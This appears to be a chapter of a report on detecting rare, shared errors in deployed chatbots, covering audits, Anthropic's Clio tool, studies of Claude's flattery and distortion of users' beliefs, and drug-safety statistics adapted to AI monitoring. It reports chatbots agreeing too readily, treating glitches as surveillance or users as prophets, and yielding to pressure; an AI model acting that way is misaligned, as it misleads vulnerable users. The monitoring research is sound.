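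Averaging over the four assistants also hid a large fault in one of them. The full report by the EBU and BBC found significant sourcing problems in an average of 31% of answers across all four, but the rate was 72% for Gemini and below 25% for each of the others.

### The dispute over the developer interface

Auditors often question a model through the company's application programming interface (API), which lets software send thousands of questions automatically. People who use the chatbot itself may also get web search, safeguards and the company's standing instructions. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Anthropic objected to the election test on these grounds, telling NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the API. The nonprofit replied that it had checked Claude's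 answers through both the API and the website and found them comparable.

The objection is plausible. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that in 2024 Anthropic announced a trial in which election questions to its chatbot would trigger a pop-up directing users to a voting information site. An API test would not have shown the pop-up. On 14 October 2026 the company announced further safeguards, and The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026) reports that these included official data on matters such as polling places. Answers collected in October could therefore date from before or after the change. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) concludes that a score from one interface is not a dependable guide to the other.

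Chatbot products aren't necessarily better than the API. Wu and colleagues entered about a tenth of their medical test into finished products by hand, and the results were worse than through the API wherever they could compare the two. They ran the two sets of tests in different but overlapping months, so changes to the models may explain some of the gap.

An auditor can settle such a dispute by running a random sample of the panel's questions through both interfaces on the same day and publishing both sets of answers. If 300 unrelated questions show no difference in accuracy, then by the 3/*n* rule the share of questions that would differ is below about 1%. Otherwise, the chatbot's answers are the better guide to what the public hears.

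NPR's own test of five chatbots shows that the form of the conversation also matters. All five declined at first to recommend candidates. After two or three prompts, often including a remark that the user was in a hurry, four listed candidates. A test panel with only one prompt per question would have recorded five refusals.

### Questions that nobody thought to ask

The sources of test questions leave gaps. Google's autocomplete reflects what people type into a search engine, and people may tell a chatbot much more about their situation. The election test had no Spanish questions until September, when it added four, for three states. The services gave no usable answer to 32% of the Spanish voting questions, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. In a separate test of six models, ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found that three lost more than 20% of their accuracy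 in Spanish. Auditors using only English questions would have missed both problems, however often they repeated the test.

The Good–Turing estimate approximates the share of future questions that will belong to types missing from a random sample of real questions. Once the sample is sorted by type, the estimate is the number of types that appear exactly once divided by the number of questions. If 1,200 types appear once among 10,000 questions, about 12% of future questions will be of a type that the sample doesn't contain.

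That calculation depends on grouping together the questions that the model handles in the same way, and nobody knows in advance which ones those are. Grouping them by subject, for example, would not have revealed the sycophancy of April 2025.

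## Looking for shared errors in the conversations themselves

Companies store the conversations people have with their chatbots, so they can find out what people ask. But there are far too many conversations for human reviewers to read, and users often include details they wouldn't want a stranger to see. Anthropic built a tool called Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights, to deal with both problems. AI models read the conversations, and researchers see only descriptions of large groups of them.

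### How Clio groups conversations

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, in *Clio*, describe five steps:

1. Software records several attributes of each conversation, called facets. It counts some directly, such as the number of messages. A language model writes others, such as a short description of the topic.
2. A second model turns each description into a long list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm called k-means then sorts the descriptions into clusters.
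3. A language model looks at examples from each cluster and writes a title and a summary.
4. The tool arranges thousands of narrow clusters under a few dozen broad headings.
5. Researchers explore the clusters on a map or as a tree. They can colour the map by another facet, for instance to see where the model often refuses to answer.

Four measures protect privacy. The model that describes each conversation and the model that summarises each cluster are both instructed to leave out private details. The tool discards any cluster with too few accounts or conversations. Another model then reads the summaries and removes any that still contain private information, including anything that could identify a small group, such as a business with 15 employees. These measures give no mathematical guarantee of privacy, but an audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final clusters.

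Tamkin and colleagues tested the tool on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew. It put 94% under the right heading, compared with 5% for random guessing. They estimate that running it on 100,000 conversations costs about $49, so price is not the main obstacle to using such a tool often.

The tool's minimum cluster size protects privacy but can hide rare types of question. If a question comes up once in 100,000 conversations, a sample of a million contains about ten examples, and the tool may discard so few. The published analyses also leave out business customers, including companies that build their own apps on Claude, so they would miss an error that reaches people through those apps.

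Researchers can sort conversations by topic or by any other facet they can put into words, such as how the model behaved. Clustering by behaviour can group medical and business conversations in which the model made the same mistake, provided somebody thought to ask about that behaviour.

### Distorted beliefs, values and actions

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace users' own value judgments with Claude's, or lead users to act against their values. A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, so they rated the potential for each kind of distortion, not whether it had happened.

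A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on a scale from none to severe. Confirming a user's delusion counts as severe potential for false beliefs, for example, while failing to correct a minor statistic counts as mild. Anthropic's summary of the study gives approximately these rates:

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
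|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

At a rate of 1 in 1,300, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. The risk varies widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of the total.

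Claude rarely invented the false beliefs. Most commonly, a user brought a suspicion or a grand idea, Claude agreed emphatically, and the user built on the answer. Some users described everyday events, such as technical glitches, and Claude treated them as proof of organised surveillance. In other conversations, it agreed that the user was a prophet or had solved a famous problem in physics. These subjects have little in common, but Claude made the same error in each by agreeing too readily, as GPT-4o did.

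Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs up than average. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their values, for instance by sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it. But users who had adopted false beliefs still gave good ratings. A company that looked for errors only in conversations rated thumbs down might therefore find users who regret sending a message but miss those who now falsely believe that their colleagues are spying on them.

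In the same rated conversations, moderate and severe potential for distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but a new model alone would more likely have produced a sudden jump than a rise that continued over several months. People may have grown more willing to discuss personal problems. Or users may have sent fewer complaints about basic mistakes as the models made fewer of them, so that personal conversations made up more of the sample. A shift towards riskier subjects cannot explain all of the rise, because the rate also rose within those subjects.

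Sharma and colleagues had to rely on rated conversations because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for only a limited time. To compare model versions over several years, a company would need to run the same analysis every month and keep the totals.

### Flattery in requests for guidance

Anthropic's study of personal guidance measured a narrower fault, flattery, in about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the model had spoken frankly, held its position when challenged and given only as much praise as an idea deserved. The study found flattering answers in 9% of all the conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic concentrated on relationships because they accounted for about 1,100 of the roughly 3,400 flattering conversations, despite making up only 12% of the sample.

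Users objected to Claude's answers in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. The rate of flattery was 18% when users objected and 9% when they didn't. The researchers identified the ways people applied pressure, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or adding a flood of one-sided detail, and invented scenarios that used them. During training, the model gave two answers to each scenario, and another copy of Claude graded how well the answers followed Anthropic's written principles for its behaviour.

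To check the result, the researchers took real conversations in which earlier models had flattered the user. They gave the new model part of each one, presenting the earlier answers as its own, and graded what it wrote next. This is a hard test because models tend to stay consistent with their previous answers. Claude Opus 4.7 flattered users about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationships, and less often in guidance conversations overall. Anthropic does not attribute the whole improvement to the new training data, because many other things also changed between the two models. But if training on the relationship scenarios reduced flattery on other subjects, those subjects probably belong to the same question type as relationships.

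A tester could find out how far the flattery error is shared by writing several versions of the questions in a suspicious cluster, putting each to the model many times and calculating ρ as before. The rate of flattery doesn't measure this, just as the 95% scores didn't for the two models earlier. The log isn't enough either, because it usually contains only one answer to each question.

### Distress among ChatGPT users

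OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the shares of weekly users and of messages that show possible signs of three problems. Platformer converted the shares of users into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users at the time.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
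| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The message figure for suicide also includes less explicit signs and thoughts of suicide without a plan. The categories overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice.

These numbers are estimates of how many vulnerable people a bad answer could reach. They don't measure how many received one, or whether ChatGPT contributed to anyone's distress. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced undesirable answers in real conversations by 65% for the first two problems and about 80% for the third. But it gave no starting rate for those conversations, so the number of remaining bad answers is unknown.

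Later publications give new figures only for exposure. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) updates the number of weekly users to more than 900 million, but not the rates of distress. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that fewer than 2% of teenagers use ChatGPT for more than three hours without a break. Multiplying the 2025 rates by today's 1.2 billion users would assume that neither the users nor the model had changed, and OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially.

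### Why rare faults are hard to count

OpenAI compares its task to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose a fault occurs in one conversation in 6,000, and a classifier finds every case but also flags 0.1% of harmless conversations. In 1.5 million conversations, it will produce 250 correct flags and about 1,500 false ones, so about one flag in seven is correct. Counting every flag as a fault would make the fault appear about seven times as common as it is.

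Epidemiologists use a standard correction, named after Rogan and Gladen:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate)/(detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, the classifier flags 0.1167% of conversations, detects 100% of the cases and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The formula gives a true rate of 0.0167%, or 1 in 6,000 conversations.

The formula needs an extremely precise false-alarm rate. Using 0.11% would give a true rate of 1 in 15,000, while using 0.12% would give a negative result. Suppose people read 10,000 harmless conversations to measure the false-alarm rate and find ten false alarms. The 95% range for that rate would run from about 0.05% to 0.18%, so the true rate could be anything from zero to about 1 in 1,500. Estimating the true rate to within 20% would take about 3.5 million harmless conversations, more than twice as many as in the whole study.

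Checking the flags takes much less reading. If people read a random 300 of the 1,750 flagged conversations and find 43 real cases, there are about 250 real cases among all the flags, with a 95% range of about 180 to 320. This estimate leaves out the cases the classifier missed. If the classifier found only 80% of all real cases, about 60 more would be among the nearly 1.5 million unflagged conversations. A reader who checked 10,000 of those would probably find none, and by the 3/*n* rule that result would still allow for as many as 450 missed cases.

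*Who's in Charge?* flagged only 1 in 6,000 conversations for severe distortion of actions, so its classifier's false-alarm rate must have been much lower than 0.1%. But many of those flags could be wrong. The study's main validation result is that more than 95% of Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of a human's. By that standard, rating a moderate case as severe counts as agreement. Moderate cases were about 50 times as common as severe ones, so if Opus had rated just one in 100 of them too high, they would make up about half of the severe flags. The first screening step also missed slightly more than 10% of the relevant conversations. Sharma and colleagues advise against treating the rates as precise.

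Any correction also depends on people reading real conversations, which Clio is designed to avoid. In the guidance study, staff checked a small number of grades by hand, using only conversations that users had shared through the feedback button. Users are more likely to rate very good or very bad answers, so a false-alarm rate measured on those conversations may not apply to the rest. Human readers also disagree with each other. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge answers to users in distress, the clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

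A change in a fault's rate is easier to measure than the rate itself. Suppose a new version of the model raises the number of flags from 1,750 to 2,000 in samples of the same size. Chance would almost never produce such a difference. If the false-alarm rate has stayed the same, all 250 additional flags are real, and the fault's rate has doubled. But a new version may write in a different style and trigger more false alarms, so people should still check a sample of flags from both versions.

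### Errors that the grader shares

Claude models graded Claude's answers in both of Anthropic's studies. As the comparisons of AI graders showed, a model tends to accept mistakes it would make itself. This is probably a more serious problem for factual errors than for flattery, which a grader can often recognise from the wording. A factual error that the grader shares won't appear in the results, no matter how many conversations the company analyses.

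For medical facts, a company could give the grader an up-to-date reference text to compare each answer against. Somebody has to choose the reference, so this works best for subjects that already have an authoritative source, such as drug interactions or voting deadlines.

The conversations give a little evidence of what users did with the advice. In 0.048% of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that the user had adopted a false belief or acted on one, and in 0.018% they found signs that the user had acted against their own values. They consider both figures lower limits, because someone who regrets taking advice may never return to the conversation to say so. In the guidance study, 22% of people mentioned other sources of support, such as family, friends or professionals. The rest may have had other advisers too, so we can't tell from the log how many people relied on Claude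 alone.

### Letting outsiders choose the questions

A company that analyses its own conversations also decides what to look for. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies, each covering about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The groups were free to publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic. According to Anthropic's account of the pilot, the company could review their results only for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and details that might help people break its rules.

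Stanford University's Social and Language Technologies Lab found that more than half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. People were most likely to bring such tasks when they wanted professional guidance, especially on legal or financial matters. This suggests that each wrong decision could do a lot of damage. But people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations and usually adapted what Claude produced, which gives them a chance to notice mistakes.

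The University of Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab studied how people feel while they use Claude. Its early results show that users tended to push back when Claude refused or disagreed. A cluster with many objections may therefore contain correct answers that people didn't want, so objections are an unreliable sign of error. The third group, METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, studied how much time coding agents save. None of these studies measured how often Claude's advice was wrong.

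The main difficulty was wording the questions. A researcher writes a question, such as what type of guidance a person is asking for, and Claude answers it for every conversation. Poor wording can put conversations in misleading categories, and nobody can read the originals to check. Anthropic's staff handle this by revising their questions over several weeks. The outside groups couldn't, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review.

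They practised instead on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that had worked well on it gave misleading categories when the groups applied them to Claude. An error rate measured on WildChat would have the same weakness if researchers used it in the correction formula.

Sample size also limits the search for rare faults. At a rate of 1 in 6,000, 250,000 conversations contain about 42 cases, and dividing those by subject or language would leave only a few in each group. Anthropic also found the pilot slow and expensive to run, and had not yet decided how far the pilot could expand. It published the combined results from each project, so other researchers can examine the categories, though not the conversations behind them.

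### Looking for warning signs in the answers

Another approach is to look only for behaviours in a model's answers that could contribute to psychological harm, rather than try to infer harm from a transcript. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Microsoft researchers Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) chose eight such behaviours. Four are claims by the model to have consciousness, emotions, a body or human experiences. The other four are encouraging the user to become attached to the model, presenting the model as a substitute for human relationships, promising to agree whatever the evidence, and helping the user violate someone's privacy.

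Their best detector has two stages. A simple statistical model that needs little compute selects answers that might contain one of the behaviours, and a language model then judges only those. On answers that a person had labelled, 86% of the detector's flags were correct and it found 76% of the cases, averaged over the eight behaviours. On WildChat, the first stage cut the number of judgments the language model had to make by 97.1%.

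The detector needs only the text of the answers, so it could test several companies' chatbots. Its first stage and its judge can also come from outside the company whose model it monitors. But a smaller share of its flags would be correct in ordinary use, where these behaviours are much rarer than in the test, just as a classifier with a 0.1% false-alarm rate produces mostly false flags when the behaviour it looks for occurs at a rate of 1 in 6,000. The flags also tend to occur together in the same conversation, so, as with reworded test questions, a monitor should count affected conversations or users instead of single flags.

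This method measures the error rate for a known kind of bad behaviour. It can't detect a false statement about a medicine or a bad behaviour outside its list of eight.

### Combining weak evidence from related tasks

A hospital may use one model for several tasks and see too few errors in any one task to notice a problem. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes capability-based monitoring, which pools the errors from all tasks that rely on the same ability, such as summarising or translating.

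They imagine a hospital where a model summarises patients' stays, drafts notes from recorded appointments and writes instructions for patients going home. The model occasionally leaves out information in each task, but the hospital sees no clear pattern until it examines the omissions from all three together. The omissions happen when the input is too long, and adding a step that shortens the input fixes the problem in all three.

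Pooling counts across tasks can reveal an increase that could pass for chance in any single task. Suppose three tasks each normally produce four omissions a month, and one month each produces eight. For a single task, chance alone would produce eight or more about 5% of the time, so a hospital might reasonably ignore the increase. Chance would produce 24 or more across all three only about 0.15% of the time.

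Pooling can also hide an error. If only one task rises to eight and the others stay at four, the total is 16, and a total at least that high would occur by chance about 16% of the time. The combined count is then less informative than the count for the affected task. Pooling helps when the tasks fail together, so a hospital should look at both the separate and the combined figures, and allow for the extra false alarms from making several comparisons.

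Choosing groups poses the same problem as finding question types. Kellogg and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a complete list of capabilities, that many measures still need human reviewers, and that AI graders need monitoring themselves. Staff may also use a model without telling the hospital. Unlike the operator of a public chatbot, a hospital can compare a summary with the patient's notes, so it can find omissions without waiting for someone to be harmed.

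Because many hospitals use the same few models, Kellogg and colleagues also suggest that hospitals monitor the models jointly. The hospitals wouldn't have to share patient data or models, but they would need to record their use of AI in a standard way. An error that appears once a year in each of 50 hospitals could then show up about once a week across all 50.

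## How drug-safety surveillance finds a signal, and what carries over to advice

A classifier can flag a conversation in which a chatbot told someone to stop taking a medicine, but the conversation rarely shows what happened to that person afterwards. If they fell ill, they or their doctor could report it. In a field called pharmacovigilance, medicines regulators have collected reports of suspected harm for decades, and statisticians have developed ways to find patterns in them.

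### From a report to a warning

Trials before approval are too small to reveal every side effect. If a medicine causes a serious reaction in one patient in 10,000, there is a 74% chance that no patient in a 3,000-person trial will have it. In *Development of a European Union Time-Indexed Reference Dataset*, Kefala, Painter and colleagues (2026) analysed 30 years of official European product information and found that 25.5% of the listed side effects were identified only after the medicine was on sale.

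Patients, health professionals and companies report suspected reactions to medicines. Software searches the reports for combinations of a medicine and a reaction that occur unusually often, and any such combination is a signal. Experts then assess whether the medicine probably caused the reaction, and the regulator decides how to respond, for example by adding a warning or restricting the medicine's use.

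Few signals get that far. According to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), the agency's database received about 1.77 million reports in 2025. Staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail and closed 74% of them. They passed 33 to the agency's safety committee, and national authorities added another 27. By the end of the year, the committee had recommended changes to the product information for 26 of these 60 and routine monitoring for 12. Most of the others were still under assessment.

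The FDA, the US regulator, describes one such assessment in a white paper on data mining. Reports about Hydroxycut, a weight-loss supplement, included unusually many cases of liver damage. Investigators reviewed the patients' clinical records and found that the timing was consistent with the supplement being the cause. In most cases they found no other explanation. The supplement came off the market in May 2009.

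### Comparing reports with other reports

A database of reports doesn't show how many people took a medicine without trouble, so nobody can calculate a rate of harm from it. Disproportionality analysis instead compares the share of one product's reports that concern a given harm with the same share for other products.

Suppose a database contains 14,000 reports about AI models, and investigators want to know whether one model wrongly tells people to stop taking their medicines. All the numbers are invented.

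| | Reports about stopping a medicine | All other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model under investigation | *a* = 40 | *b* = 1,960 | 2,000 |
| Other models | *c* = 60 | *d* = 11,940 | 12,000 |

Investigators can compare the two rows in two ways:

proportional reporting ratio = [*a*/(*a* + *b*)]/[*c*/(*c* + *d*)] = 2%/0.5% = 4

reporting odds ratio = *ad*/*bc* = 4.06

*Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) sets three minimum criteria for a signal: at least three reports, a proportional reporting ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from those expected if the product and the harm were unrelated. Chance alone produces a value of 4 or more about one time in twenty. In the example, chi-squared is about 54, so the combination easily counts as a signal.

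When Evans and colleagues applied the criteria to UK reports on 15 new drugs, they found 481 signals. Of these, 70% were already known side effects, which suggests that the method finds real reactions. Another 13% probably came from the patients' underlying diseases, and 17% needed further evaluation. Advice models would also produce misleading signals from underlying disease, because many people who ask a chatbot about medicines are already ill.

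The two ratios are almost equal when the harm makes up a small share of the reports. *The reporting odds ratio and its advantages over the proportional reporting ratio* (2004) argues for the odds ratio because analysts can then apply the principles of a case–control study, in which choosing a comparison group is an explicit step. A common criterion for a signal is at least three reports and a 95% range entirely above 1. *Adverse event reporting of four anti-Calcitonin gene-related peptide monoclonal antibodies* uses this criterion for migraine drugs. The range in the example is 2.7 to 6.1.

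According to the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017), the choice of threshold matters more than the choice of ratio. A low threshold produces more false signals than staff can investigate, and a high one delays or prevents the discovery of real reactions.

Both ratios correct for some differences in how readily people report. If users of one model complain twice as often about everything, *a* and *b* both double and the ratios stay the same. If people rarely report problems with medicines, whichever model they use, *a* and *c* shrink together and the ratios hardly change. But neither ratio can correct for people reporting this harm especially readily for this model.

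### Shrinking the small counts

A ratio of observed to expected reports can be enormous by chance when it is based on only one or two reports. DuMouchel's *Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables* (1999) searched FDA reports on 1,398 drugs and 952 reactions, which make more than 1.3 million combinations. Most of these combinations had one report or none. If the expected number of reports for a combination is 0.0001, a single report is 10,000 times the expected number.

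Bayesian methods start from the assumption that most ratios are near 1, and move away from it only as reports accumulate. A simplified version adds the same constant *k* to both counts:

shrunken ratio = (observed reports + *k*)/(expected reports + *k*)

With *k* = 2, a single report where 0.0001 were expected gives a ratio of 1.5 instead of 10,000. With 100 reports where 25 were expected, the ratio falls only from 4 to 3.8. The FDA's method uses the data to determine how much to shrink each ratio, and it reduces a ratio of 10,000 based on one report to almost 1.

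*A Bayesian neural network method for adverse drug reaction signal generation* (Bate, Lindquist and Edwards, 1998) applied another Bayesian method to the World Health Organization's database of nearly two million reports. The method gave an early signal of the link between captopril, a blood-pressure medicine, and coughing. It also avoided a false signal for digoxin and rashes, which often appear in the same reports only because both are common in the database.

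Statistical screening still leaves many results for people to review. In a trial on one quarterly update, the method picked out 1,004 combinations, of which 307 were potentially serious. Of those, 53 involved new drugs, and only 12 were missing from the reference sources that Bate and colleagues checked. A database of reports about ten AI models and 1,000 question types would have 10,000 combinations to screen, so it would need both shrinkage and human review.

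### When the other models have the same fault

Suppose the other models in the example also wrongly tell people to stop taking their medicines. Now 240 of the 12,000 reports about them, or 2%, concern this fault, the same share as for the model under investigation. The ratio was 4 and is now 1, so the signal disappears, even though total complaints about the fault have risen from 100 to 280.

One large competitor with the same fault can hide it. If that competitor accounts for half of the 12,000 reports and the remaining models don't have the fault, 150 of the 12,000 concern stopping a medicine. The ratio is then 1.6, below the threshold of 2. Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so this could happen regularly.

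The method works for medicines because the comparison group is varied. The European Medicines Agency guideline assumes that the other reports cover a diverse selection of products, most of which are not associated with the reaction. An antibiotic, a sleeping pill and a vaccine are unlikely to share a rare side effect. But chatbots all do much the same job, and a database of AI reports would compare them mainly with each other.

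Comparing similar products can reveal a fault that only one of them has. For more than 60 years, doctors used propylthiouracil and methimazole interchangeably to treat children with Graves' disease, a thyroid disorder. When FDA scientists compared adverse-event reports for the two drugs, they found strong signals of severe liver damage for propylthiouracil but not for methimazole. Doctors now largely restrict propylthiouracil to women in the first three months of pregnancy.

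A dominant product weakens the comparison even if no other product shares its fault. Some methods, such as the FDA's Bayesian one, calculate the expected count from the whole database, including the product's own reports, so the ratio of observed to expected reports cannot exceed 1 divided by the product's share of all reports. The ratio could reach 10 for a model with 10% of the reports but only about 1.1 for one with 90%, even if every complaint about stopping a medicine concerned that model.

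Suppose people reported problems with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in proportion to the share of US adults who use each one (44%, 24% and 6% in Pew's survey). ChatGPT would account for 59% of the reports, so its ratio could never exceed 1.7.

The proportional reporting ratio has no such ceiling, because its comparison group excludes the product's own reports. But it becomes imprecise when there are few reports about other products. If the model under investigation had 12,600 of the 14,000 reports, with the shares still at 2% and 0.5%, the comparison would depend on seven complaints about other models. The 95% range for the ratio would be 1.9 to 8.5, wider than the 2.7 to 6.0 in the original example, even though the model itself would have more than six times as many complaints.

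Comparing each month with earlier months can reveal some faults that comparing models with each other misses. If complaints about stopping medicines suddenly rise from 0.5% to 2% of all reports, investigators have a reason to look for a cause, even if every model is equally affected. The European Medicines Agency recommends watching for similar changes in drug reports, which can point to a manufacturing fault or a new way of using a medicine. It warns that growing use and publicity also increase the number of reports, and that researchers have done little to test how well these methods work.

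To find a fault that every model has had from the beginning, someone has to check the answers against an independent standard, such as medical guidelines. The fault won't show up as a difference between models or as a sudden rise in errors.

### Checking after every new report

Investigators want to check the data often so they can find a fault as early as possible, but each check is another chance for a false alarm. An ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate per check has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm over ten evenly spaced checks. A sequential test uses a stricter threshold to keep that chance at 5% over the whole monitoring period.

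US vaccine researchers needed such a test when they began checking medical records every week. They work with the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention set up with several health maintenance organizations in 1990. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* dates the introduction of its rapid checks to 2005. The usual method is the maximised sequential probability ratio test. For *c* observed cases and μ expected ones, with *c* larger than μ, its score is

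score = *c* ln(*c*/μ) − (*c* − μ)

The score compares how well the data fit a normal risk with how well they fit a raised risk, using whatever increase fits best. The researchers choose the threshold before they start. If they plan to stop once the expected number of cases reaches ten and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, the threshold is about 3.47.

Suppose we apply this method to advice, and by now we would have expected four complaints about stopping a medicine. Ten complaints give a score of 3.16, which is too low to raise the alarm, but eleven give 4.13, which is enough. A single test planned for this moment would have needed only nine, so being able to check at any time requires two more complaints.

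*Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes using the test on past records of about eight million insured people. The test detected the known risks of four out of five drugs and produced no signal for two control drugs.

The result depends heavily on the expected number. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes an early trial in which an older whooping-cough vaccine seemed to carry a lower risk of seizures than a newer one, which contradicted earlier studies. The researchers found strong trends over time in the recorded seizure rates, most likely because data collection had improved. A chatbot's audience can also change quickly. If the number of users doubles while the expected number of complaints stays the same, the test will soon raise a false alarm.

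### Comparing groups of users

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a sequential test that compares groups of people who use the same system. The test doesn't use other products for comparison, so it can still work when those products share the fault. It looks for evidence that a group files more than β times its fair share of the reports. For example, if a group makes up 10% of users and β is 2, the threshold is 20% of the reports.

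Each group has a score that starts at zero. After every report,

new score = old score + ln[1 + λ(*x* − βμ)]

where *x* is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 if it doesn't, μ is the group's share of users, and λ is a number between 0 and 1.

Dai and colleagues call this a betting-style test, because the score is the logarithm of a gambler's money. The gambler starts with €1 and repeatedly bets that the next report will come from the group, with λ setting the size of the bet. In the example, λ = 1, so a report from the group multiplies the money by 1.8 and any other report multiplies it by 0.8. If the group files exactly 20% of the reports, the gambler breaks even on average, since 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1. If the group files half of the reports, the money typically grows by 44% with every two reports.

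The threshold is ln(number of groups/α), where α is the accepted chance of a false alarm. With 29 groups and α = 10%, a gambler has to turn €1 into €290, which is a score of ln(290) = 5.67. In a fair or unfavourable game, the chance of ever doing so is at most 1 in 290. There is one gambler for each group, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 29 in 290, or 10%, however often anyone checks.

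If the group in the example files half of the reports, a gambler who always uses λ = 1 typically needs about 31 reports to reach €290. The real test usually takes longer because it starts with no bet and adjusts λ as reports come in.

A group can also file many reports because its members are quicker to complain. Dai and colleagues handle this by assuming that the group files at most *b* times as many reports per case of harm as the whole population does. A group that exceeds β times its fair share of reports then has at least β/*b* times the average risk. With β = 1.75 and *b* = 1.25, its risk is at least 40% above average. If *b* could be as large as β, the result is no evidence of extra harm, and *b* can't be estimated from the reports alone.

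### Replaying the myocarditis reports

Dai and colleagues tested the method on real reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. The reports came from VAERS, the US reporting system for vaccines, and the researchers replayed them in the order they arrived in 2021. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex, and set β at 2 and α at 10%.

The betting-style test flagged men aged 18–29 after 61 reports, on 23 March, and boys aged 12–17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. With β raised to 3, it flagged the young men after 80 reports, on 5 April. Later studies confirmed that young men were the group most at risk. The order of the reports made some difference, because when the researchers shuffled them 100 times, the test flagged at least one group within the first 100 reports in only about 80 of the shuffles.

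The replay makes the task look easier than it would have been, because the researchers already knew to look at myocarditis. They suggest that published case studies could have prompted a regulator to look at it in early 2021. Without such a hint, a regulator might have had to monitor 1,000 possible reactions in all 29 groups. Keeping the overall chance of a false alarm at 10% would then require a score of 12.6 instead of 5.67, which would take roughly twice as many reports.

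The test also compares each group's share of the reports with its share of vaccinated people, and doesn't allow for how common the illness normally is in that group. Young men get myocarditis more often than most people even without a vaccine. A harmless vaccine could therefore have triggered the same alarm, though probably later.

In a second experiment, Dai and colleagues simulated complaints about rejected mortgage applications. They counted a rejection as harm if the applicant had a healthy level of debt, and they varied who was likely to complain. With β = 1.2, the betting-style test flagged a group after an average of 638 reports when applicants with healthy finances complained most, and after 403 when they complained least. In both cases, the first group flagged had about 1.7 times the average risk. With β = 1.8, the averages rose to about 16,400 and 4,600 reports, so requiring a somewhat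 larger disparity can make the test much slower.

For an advice model, the groups could be users who share a language or an age band. Dai and colleagues note that a group could also be everyone who received the same batch of a medicine. The nearest equivalent for advice is everyone who used the same version of a model. The test requires knowing each group's share of users, which usually only the company knows. It also does not detect a fault that harms all groups equally, as the sycophancy of April 2025 seemed to do.

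### Why advice is harder to monitor than medicines

Drug-safety databases receive reports of only some of the cases that occur, and reports about advice could be even scarcer. In the earlier example, one misled user in 10,000 noticed the error and reported it. If 50,000 people are misled, the chance of receiving the three reports that a signal requires is 88%. If 1,000 are misled, it is less than 1 in 6,000. The ratios can correct for a general reluctance to report, but they can't detect a signal when too few reports arrive.

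Many people who receive bad advice don't know that anything went wrong. A patient who develops a rash can see it, but someone who has adopted a false belief or never heard about a necessary test sees no reason to complain. Health professionals can recognise harm that patients miss, and in 2025 only about 6% of the reports to the European Medicines Agency's database came directly from patients and consumers. But a doctor who treats someone for the effects of stopping a medicine may never learn that a chatbot suggested stopping.

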